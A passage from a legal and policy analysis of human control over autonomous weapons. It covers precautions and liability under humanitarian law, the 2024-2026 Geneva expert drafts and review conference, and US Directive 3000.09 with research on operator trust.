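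In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that live human control is a poor safeguard because operators trust machines too much or too little, cannot stay fully alert and cannot supervise a large swarm. He would rely instead on "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from Cummings, in which people select a lawful target or class of targets before the fighting starts and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. He expects them to make better decisions than an operator in the middle of a battle because they have time to think.

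This is a good argument for careful testing, but Heller underestimates operators and expects too much of certifiers. He cites research suggesting that expertise does not reduce over-reliance on machines, but the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, and Alpha Battery's officers held fire. Patriot's developers, meanwhile, did not fully fix the errors that tests had revealed. A military could certify a weapon thoroughly and still keep an abort link for changes that certification cannot detect, such as a bus turning onto the road after launch.

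The ICRC states the duty to cancel in much the same terms as the treaty, and acknowledges that the practical meaning of these precautions is often controversial. Its conditions for effective supervision, which include a way to intervene, fit better with the view that attackers must keep the means of learning that an attack should be cancelled or suspended. However, the ICRC offered them as conditions for supervising a machine, not as an interpretation of "becomes apparent".

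A working link between operator and weapon is probably best seen as one of several feasible precautions. An attacker should have to maintain the link when doing so is likely to spare civilians with little military disadvantage, as with a slow weapon that searches a town for an hour. The link is less important for a weapon that attacks a warship far from any civilian vessel.

### Violation or accident

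Queguiner explains that the drafters worded the rules on precautions flexibly because mistakes are inevitable in war, but maintains that the rules still set clear standards of conduct. Whether an attacker met those standards depends on what the attacker did and could reasonably have known at the time, not on the outcome alone. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule of proportionality if five deaths would not have been excessive.

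The same reasoning covers many malfunctions. If a well-tested missile breaks a fin and falls on a house, killing people inside, their deaths are an accident if nobody had reason to expect the failure. The case is different if the crew knew the fin was cracked.

When an attacker misidentifies a target, the mistaken belief must have been reasonable as well as sincere. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher think doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and that an autonomous weapon should hold fire whenever such an attacker would. The Protocol contains a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools, and this category could reasonably include buses. There is some disagreement about whether this second presumption is also part of customary law.

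A failure is foreseeable if it has already occurred in tests. If a weapon mistook buses for trucks in testing, an army cannot plausibly claim that the same mistake in war was unforeseeable. Failures in combat also make later ones foreseeable. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after continuing to use a weapon that the operator knew had behaved unpredictably, especially if that behavior had violated humanitarian law.

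But a warning may not reach the operator, as happened with Patriot's false tracks. If a similar case involved civilians, the operator might have acted reasonably on what they knew, while the people who withheld the information might not have.

If a weapon destroys a bus and the army records it as a truck, no failure appears in the weapon's record, and the next commander has no reason to doubt the weapon. An army that never investigates its strikes could therefore go on treating every failure as unforeseeable. The duty of constant care offers a basis for objecting to this, because it applies to military operations as a whole, not just to the moment of an attack.

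### What a weapons review can catch

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher believe that customary law also requires states outside the Protocol to review a weapon before using it, although some commentators dispute this. For parties to the Protocol, the duty begins earlier, when the weapon is being studied and developed.

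The duty to review weapons also covers methods of warfare, meaning the tactics and procedures for using a weapon. Assigning thirty weapons to one operator could well count as a method. If so, a party to Additional Protocol I would have to review that arrangement as well as the weapon. A state outside the treaty might have to review only the weapon, because lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires reviews of methods.

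According to Schmitt and Thurnher, even a thorough review covers only the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse. It generally leaves proportionality and feasible precautions for later, because they depend on where and when a commander uses the weapon. A weapon that reliably finds trucks in an empty desert could therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to use in a town.

Schmitt and Thurnher recommend that lawyers work closely with engineers to understand how they measured reliability. This is important because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose testers show a weapon 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are buses, and it gets everything right except that it classifies every bus as a truck:

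980 ÷ 1,000 = 98 per cent accuracy

A lawyer who saw only that figure might approve a weapon that attacks every bus it meets.

Boulanin and colleagues hold that any significant modification requires a new review. That should include a software update that changes how the weapon recognizes targets, since the update could introduce a new error. They also conclude that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects.

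### When the state is responsible and when a person is guilty

A state can be responsible for a violation even if nobody committed a crime. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation. If one officer fails to order a feasible check and another fails to pass on a test report, their failures together could put the state in breach of its duty to take precautions, even if neither officer imagined that civilians would die.

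To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind. Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank. The soldier is not guilty, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. By the same logic, an operator who honestly failed to notice a weapon's error would not be guilty of a war crime, however careless they had been, though their military could still discipline them.

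Recklessness lies between carelessness and knowledge. A reckless commander is aware that civilians could die unlawfully and goes ahead anyway, whereas a commander with knowledge is virtually certain that they will. Heller reports that recklessness is not enough for direct responsibility under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, but is sometimes enough under customary law. Whether a reckless commander is directly responsible may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

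Even if the United Nations mission was right to suspect that the strike on Minab was a war crime, outdated intelligence and rushed planning would not prove that anyone knew the building was a school. Prosecutors would need evidence that someone had recognized the risk and ignored it, and a court that accepted recklessness as enough to convict.

A commander can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Schmitt and Thurnher write that this includes a commander who should have known that someone had programmed a weapon to commit war crimes. This form of liability is of little use when an operator has honestly missed an error, because the operator has committed no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

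Lawyers also disagree about when a weapon's designers might be criminally responsible for war crimes. Schmitt and Thurnher reject the idea that designers might be guilty unless they specifically designed the weapon to commit such crimes. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the programmer knew about this weakness but the officer who activated the weapon did not, Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. His view gives designers a stronger reason to disclose known faults, although it could also discourage them from looking for new ones.

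The campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that no one could be held responsible for some unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. Heller replies that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime, so the important question is whether autonomous weapons would do it more often. This is a fair reply for a single mistake, but a software error may be present in every copy of a weapon, unlike a soldier's misunderstanding, which does not automatically spread to other soldiers.

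Investigators also need evidence of what happened. Boulanin and colleagues argue that using a weapon lawfully requires the ability to trace its operation and effects back to the people responsible. A good log could make this easier than it is with a rifle, since it might record what the operator saw and when they pressed the button. However, none of the data recorders worked in Nathan White's case.

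### One bus, three ways

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to search a road for military trucks. Its software misidentifies a civilian bus as a truck and begins an attack that will hit the bus in 30 seconds. The decision a lawyer would examine depends on who could have prevented the strike.

| What happens | Decision to examine | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees the bus in time | Whether to stop the attack | The operator |
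| The operator is supervising thirty weapons and misses the bus | To have one person supervise thirty weapons at once | The commander, or whoever set the staffing |
| The weapon has no link | To launch it on that road at that time | The commander, relying on planners and on those who tested the weapon |

If the operator sees that the vehicle is a civilian bus, both readings of Article 57 require her to stop the attack. Letting it continue would probably be a war crime, because she would know she was killing civilians. If she is unsure, she can suspend the attack and let the weapon circle while she checks. If she needs permission to abort and her commander knowingly refuses it, the commander is responsible too. If getting permission takes longer than 30 seconds, the decision to require permission is the one that should be examined.

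With thirty weapons to supervise, the operator may never look at the right display. If she looks at each one for three seconds in turn, a full round takes 90 seconds:

30 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.33

The operator has about a one in three chance of looking at that display during the 30 seconds before impact, and she would then still have to recognize the bus and abort. With six weapons, checking every display would take 18 seconds, so she would look at each one at least once before impact.

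If the duty to cancel applies only when someone actually notices the bus, neither the operator nor her commander has breached it. But the commander may still have breached the duties of constant care and verification by making it unlikely that anyone would notice, depending on the alternatives. Launching six weapons at a time or finding four more operators might have been easy. If an enemy column was about to overrun a town and only one operator was available, launching all thirty at once might have been reasonable. The operator has committed no crime by honestly failing to notice the bus. The commander might have, but probably only if they recognized the danger and the court accepted recklessness as sufficient.

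Without a link, nobody can cancel the attack, so the lawyer has to examine the launch. Suppose tests showed that the weapon mistakes one bus in fifty for a truck, and that twenty buses an hour use the road. If no military truck comes along first, the chance that the weapon attacks a bus during a one-hour search is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

A five-minute search would encounter fewer than two buses on average, and the risk would fall to about 3 per cent. At night, when no buses were running, the risk would be close to zero. A commander who knew this and still ordered a one-hour search in the daytime, without a strong military reason, would have failed to take a feasible precaution. If tests had shown that the weapon almost never made this mistake, and buses rarely used the road, the deaths would more likely be an accident. If nobody had tested the weapon on buses, the commander could not have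 estimated the risk and would have had little basis for thinking the attack was lawful.

For a single launch, a one in three risk is far from virtual certainty, so the commander would be reckless at most. But if the commander repeats the search every day for ten days, the chance of hitting at least one bus rises to about 98 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was then virtually certain that civilians would die, though a court might judge each launch separately. The state would be easier to hold responsible, because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation and does not require proof of what the commander knew.

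## Whether predictability is enough: the Geneva text of 2024 to 2026

In the bus example, a commander could lawfully launch a weapon without a link if they knew the risk to buses at that hour was low. Several governments argue more generally that if a commander can anticipate an autonomous weapon's effects, human judgment before launch may be enough, without continuous supervision. The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva argued about this until the last evening of its mandate in September 2026.

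### What a user can know about a weapon

The ICRC's 2019 paper distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well its users can tell what it will do in particular circumstances). UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel, adds understandability (how well a person can grasp why the system does what it does).

A system is often reliable, predictable or understandable without being all three. An image classifier may be right in 99 per cent of tests and fail in the rest without any pattern that engineers can find, so it is reliable but its failures are unpredictable. A sensor that never works in fog is unreliable on a foggy coast, but its users know when to leave it switched off. Engineers may know from tests that a trained network always mistakes one model of tractor for a rocket launcher, without knowing why. A ship's gun that fires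 at anything approaching above a certain speed follows a rule that sailors can easily understand, but they cannot predict what it will fire at because they do not know what will approach.

Holland Michel distinguishes technical predictability, which concerns whether a system performs as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which concerns how far people can anticipate its individual actions. His example is a drone that maps tunnels. Even if the drone works perfectly, its operators do not know what it will find, so they cannot know exactly what it will do. More testing improves technical predictability, but it does not help a commander predict who will drive down a road in an hour's time.

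Understandability helps people extend a prediction to untested conditions. For example, an operator who knows only that a weapon misreads vehicles in fog will distrust it in fog, but one who knows that fog blurs the outlines the weapon relies on will also distrust it in smoke and dust. However, an explanation is useful only to people who can follow it, and the engineers who can are rarely the ones operating the weapon.

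### The case for judging before launch

The argument for relying on predictability builds on Schmitt and Thurnher's view that the launch order is the decisive moment. A commander who knows what a weapon attacks, how large an area it searches and for how long can judge beforehand whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, much as a crew firing an ordinary missile does. If the commander can judge this properly, a supervisor adds little that the law requires, and might not notice a failure anyway.

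The ICRC, which wants strict new rules, accepts part of this argument. In the experts' final week, it told them that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript of the debates. In the ICRC's view, the law requires human control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

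Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Its delegate cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Israel said that people can exercise judgment in designing a weapon, setting its operating limits, planning a mission and deciding whether to activate the weapon.

The ICRC wants users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects. A commander who can only anticipate them meets just one of these three conditions.

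### A mine and a 2 per cent error rate

An anti-personnel mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, because it explodes when someone steps on it with enough force. It can also be very reliable, and anyone can understand how it works, but it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

A defender of predictability could answer that the mine supports the argument, because a commander who knows exactly what a mine does also knows not to lay it on a path to a school. This holds on the day the soldiers lay the mine. But the mine may stay active for years. By then the army may have left and families may have returned, and the commander cannot predict who will use the path.

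A more modern weapon might misidentify 2 per cent of the targets it engages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 engagements is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

This weapon is also predictable in one sense, since a commander who orders 100 engagements can expect about two mistakes. But the commander cannot tell in advance which engagements will be mistakes, only that each has a 2 per cent chance of being one. The error rate can be a reason to go ahead with all 100 engagements or with none, but not a reason to stop a particular one.

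Someone who can see the targets may do better. Suppose an operator notices something odd in 80 per cent of the mistaken engagements and in 5 per cent of the correct ones. When the operator notices something odd, the chance that the target is wrong is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25 per cent

An operator who stopped every such engagement would stop six or seven of the 100 and prevent, on average, 1.6 of the two mistakes. About five of the stopped attacks would have been sound, and losing them matters much more in air defence than in a search for trucks. The 80 per cent detection rate is also optimistic for an operator who sees only the weapon's own classification.

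### Narrower limits or an accepted error rate

Commanders can reduce the number of mistakes by restricting where, when and against what they use a weapon. The share of mistaken engagements depends on the place as well as the weapon. Suppose a weapon recognizes 95 per cent of military vehicles and misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military.

| | Front-line road | Town road |
|---|---|---|
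| Military vehicles passing | 90 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles passing | 10 | 990 |
| Military vehicles engaged | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles engaged | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Share of engagements that are wrong | 0.1% | 51% |

The same software is almost always right on one road and wrong about half the time on the other. On the front-line road, an operator would have hardly any errors to catch, as long as the commander is right about the traffic. If the front moves and refugees start using that road, someone has to notice, because the error rate will rise even though the weapon has not changed.

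If a weapon has a 2 per cent error rate, capping it at five engagements leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake. Over twenty such missions, or 100 engagements, that chance rises to 87 per cent. The cap therefore achieves little if the next weapon takes off at once, but it helps if people first check what the last one hit.

Armies could also accept the 2 per cent, as they already accept that some shells go astray. By Heller's standard, the weapon only has to make no more mistakes than soldiers do. But a stray shell usually lands fairly near its target, so a commander can find out who is nearby before firing. A weapon that misidentifies its targets may strike anything that resembles a target, anywhere in the area it searches.

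An attacker must also take feasible precautions even when the error rate is acceptable. If the operator in the earlier example could cut the expected number of mistakes from 2 to 0.4 with reasonable effort, it would be hard to justify leaving the operator out on the grounds that soldiers make more mistakes.

### A person as a fail-safe

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue more generally for keeping a person involved. They think the human controller must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. They also want human control to ensure that someone is accountable for an attack and that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

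Autonomous weapons need a fail-safe because tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in a war, and an image classifier can fail on a picture that no person would find difficult. Researchers have fooled such classifiers by altering pictures so slightly that people see no difference. An army that does not know about these failures cannot include them in a weapon's error rate. But a person looking at the same scene is unlikely to make the same mistake, so a person and a machine together might avoid some of the worst errors.

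Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize that a poorly informed or overly trusting operator would be a weak fail-safe. They want operators to know about automation bias and to have enough information and time to assess a target. Under their proposal, a person would normally choose or approve the targets, but states could agree on exceptions, for example for weapons that defend against incoming projectiles.

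Their argument is most convincing for errors that would look absurd to a person. It is weaker when the operator sees only the symbol the machine displays, as the Patriot crews did. Still, a fail-safe that works only some of the time can be worth having, especially if delaying a justified attack does little harm.

An operator who is too slow to prevent the first wrong strike can still ground the other weapons. Predicting a weapon's behavior before launch does not provide this protection, because the prediction relies on the same tests that missed the fault.

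Predictability can therefore be enough for a weapon that searches a small area for a short time, if the commander knows what is in that area. The longer the weapon searches and the more often it may attack, the less a prediction can replace a person who can stop the weapon.

### Drafts from May 2025 to July 2026

The experts in Geneva had a mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. They had to do this by consensus, so any of the 128 states could block a sentence. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" of draft provisions, which he revised as the talks went on.

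The May 2025 version asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) asked them to "prevent and mitigate" it as much as possible. The old wording would have let states choose among the measures, while the new wording asks for both prevention and mitigation but no longer mentions detection. An armed force can train its operators to question a weapon without finding out whether they do. To detect automation bias, it would have to test them, for example by feeding wrong identifications into an exercise and counting how many they accept.

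The December text prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also said states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A mine on a village path could fall under the prohibition even though its behaviour is predictable, because an army that has left can no longer limit whom the mine kills.

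Another provision came closer to requiring a fail-safe. States should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralizing itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the provision with a drone that no operator can contact, as long as a timer eventually disarms it.

The December text did not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". In January 2026 the chair presented his changes to observers online, and some participants pointed out that earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability had disappeared (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

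The wording returned in the draft report of July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph of that draft required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC saw this paragraph and the prohibition on effects that an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as two parts of the same rule against indiscriminate attacks.

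The ICRC was less happy with other changes in the July draft, which no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objects as the December text had. The ICRC wanted a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military objective, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians in the afternoon. The restriction would reduce the risk that a target stops being a military objective between launch and strike, without anyone having to watch for the change.

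### Four disputed words

On 2 September 2026, two days before the deadline, delegations debated whether a weapon should have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The United Nations transcript shows broad support for the idea but much less agreement on the wording. Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep the terms. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, called predictability and reliability common sense, because any responsible user would want both.

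Others asked how predictable a weapon had to be. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Either word would make it harder to read the provision as requiring perfect predictability, which no weapon can meet, but would also let each state decide for itself what is adequate. The transcript contains no proposal for a numerical threshold or a test, and it would be hard to write one that suited both a ship's gun and a drone searching a town.

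The United Kingdom pointed out that the terms have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It was particularly concerned about "traceable". Some delegations might take this to mean tracing an attack to the person responsible, but engineers usually mean reconstructing how a system produced an output and from what data. The British delegate suggested referring only to explainability.

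Utrecht University, also speaking for a research institute, argued that predictability is already implicit in humanitarian law, because nobody can take precautions or assess proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It suggested putting the substance of the four terms into other provisions in case the disputed paragraph was dropped. Most of it was already in them, for example in the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. Traceability was the main gap, so Utrecht proposed that states keep records such as operational logs. Keeping logs is a specific task that an army can carry out, so this proposal was more practical than requiring systems to be "predictable" or "traceable".

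The chair circulated a new draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of their meaning in this context. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, he also replaced the requirement to ensure that people understand the weapon with a weaker requirement that its use and effects "can be understood". A state could meet this requirement by writing a good manual, even if no operator had read it.

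The chair deleted a paragraph in the December text against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

### Control at launch or throughout

The experts argued longest about the human role. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel objected that this phrase could suggest continuing human control over a weapon while it operates, and supported changing it to "control and human judgment". This change lets "control" include software limits and procedures as well as a person at a console. Britain, which also supported the change, said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force may need. Greece accepted the new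 wording because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

One proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. This came closest to making a fail-safe compulsory. Singapore objected that the proposal implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon and be impossible in air defence.

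Singapore was right that a person often cannot stop a single shot at a missile. But an operator can keep the capacity to intervene without controlling the weapon constantly. An air-defence operator can switch the system off between engagements, and the operator of a drone that searches for an hour needs only a working abort button. The experts could have required such a capacity where feasible, with an exception for weapons that must fire within seconds, which would have been close to what Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

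On the afternoon of 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the draft's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the text was not a step towards a binding instrument.

At the same meeting, the chair recorded how the group understood its definition. The definition covers any weapon capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention, whatever its designers intended. Patriot would therefore presumably be covered even when its crew approved every shot. The definition apparently excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular formation. This leaves a gap, because a drone sent to attack one convoy could still misidentify a bus as one of the convoy's trucks.

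### What survived on 4 September

The experts adopted their report by consensus that Friday. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The following week, diplomats described the report's contents at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Their statements and the earlier debates show what happened to several provisions.

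| Provision | Fate by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Probably kept |
| Legal review of new weapons | Kept, in line with each state's own obligations |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Missing, according to France |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Missing, according to France |
| Understanding of the weapon's use and effects | Kept as "can be understood" |
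| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | In the draft of 3 September; final wording unconfirmed |
| Measures against automation bias | Bias safeguards in the draft of 3 September; final wording unconfirmed |
| Timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Unconfirmed |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Removed on 3 September |

The ban on effects that an attacker cannot anticipate and limit probably survived. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraph with that number among those that restated existing obligations. France also said the report contained clear prohibitions. The evidence is weaker for the four disputed words. In den Bosch's summary mentions that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, but does not name predictability or reliability. France did not list the terms among the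 missing elements, though its list may have been incomplete.

The missing provision on modified weapons matters for predictability regardless of what happened to the four words, because a commander may be predicting a weapon's behavior from tests of an older version. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

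In its statement, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Panama said the report had some very important gaps, including in its practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. Italy, which had also hoped for more, noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly" under the report.

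That phrase supports the case for judging before launch, because a commander who sets the target type and search area controls the weapon indirectly. The report may still encourage states to keep an abort link, but nothing in these accounts indicates that it requires one.

### Two more years

The report then went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

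Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting it called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States praised the experts' work on control and human judgment and wanted more technical work and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the report and kept the consensus behind it.

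The conference ended with a compromise early on Saturday morning. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

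Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The group wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

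The ICRC is right to ask for both bans, because a ban on unpredictable weapons alone would allow a machine that predictably attacks every person it detects. In August the ICRC had proposed prohibiting any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which would cover such a machine. Neither ban would stop a fairly predictable weapon from occasionally mistaking a bus for a truck. To prevent such mistakes, the ICRC relies on limits to the targets, area and duration of an attack, and on people who can control its effects.

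Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the questions the experts left open in their last week of meetings. The new mandate goes somewhat further than deliberation, because it commits the parties to developing an instrument. But the Convention works by consensus, so the states that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate could also keep binding rules out of the result.

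## US Directive 3000.09 and its remedies: interfaces, training and limits on use

Armed forces can make failures easier to catch without waiting for the outcome of the Geneva talks. The US Department of Defense's governing policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets rules for the people who design, test, approve and use these weapons. It took effect in January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012.

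President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. The update could strengthen or drop any of the 2023 requirements.

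The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can follow a system's actions and their results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers nearly every step from noticing a sign of malfunction to correcting it, although an inquiry a week after a mistaken strike might satisfy it as well as an abort button would.

In Geneva, the United States resisted similar wording. IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the experts' text, and that references to explainability and traceability were also removed. This stance is compatible with the directive, since a government can want reliable weapons without accepting an international duty to build them.

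### What the directive requires

Five of the directive's requirements bear on an operator's chance of catching a failure:

- Testing: developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- Failure: the weapon must be robust enough to minimize both the probability and the consequences of failure.
- Limits: the weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.
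- Interface: trained operators must be able to understand the display readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Training: the armed services must teach operators what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and certify that they have learned it.

The 2012 version had a time limit, and the 2023 version added a limit on area. The requirement for clear procedures would have applied to the Patriot command that released missiles when an officer only meant to prepare the launchers. The directive also treats people as a part of the system that can fail. The 2012 version's list of causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, begins with human error and failures of human-machine interaction, ahead of malfunctions and coding errors.

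The interface rule helps least when the weapon misidentifies a target, because the error may not affect the system's status. The directive also sets no minimum share of failures that operators must catch in a test. A program could therefore test the weapon thoroughly and certify its operators without learning how often they would stop a mistaken attack.

It is hard to judge from outside how closely the Pentagon follows its own policies. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten military AI projects in 2026, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials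 on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and that those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The audit covered only a small sample of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and compared them with a separate memo on responsible AI rather than the directive. But if nobody monitors a weapon in service, its operators will not learn which of its identifications were wrong.

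### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not specify who must exercise that judgment, when, or on what evidence. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version.

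Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different rules, but the standard gives little help in hard cases. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander's judgment no longer applies.

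Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks. Congress might write part of the standard into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

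The Pentagon could keep its standard flexible and still make it testable. Each program would write down the level of judgment it had chosen, for example one operator for four drones with 20 seconds to object, and then show in trials that operators can exercise that judgment.

British policy has much the same gap. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, and for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British policy statement *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022) accepts either live supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. A British commander, like an American one, could therefore meet the standard with a weapon that nobody watches, although "oversight" and "control" sound stricter than the American term "judgment".

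### Showing doubt, reasons and raw evidence

A display could show the operator how likely the machine is to be right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested a version of this with 24 people in a simulated combat task. Their aid queried a target's transponder and displayed "unknown" if it got no reply, so an unknown target could be an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not.

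Showing operators a system's confidence in each case should help them more than giving them its average reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors fly simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as they flew. Those who saw the changing confidence stalled less often and more readily reversed a response that was not working. However, the pilots could feel the aircraft getting worse, and an air-defence operator gets no such feedback before the missile hits.

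Confidence figures also have to be accurate. If a weapon is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 targets it marks as 90 per cent certain will be correctly identified. If the weapon is moved to a region with different vehicles, the true number might be 70, and nothing on the screen would show the change. Even accurate figures may not improve decisions, because a person can correct a doubtful answer only if they know something the machine does not. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped participants trust the machine at the right times but did not by themselves improve their final answers.

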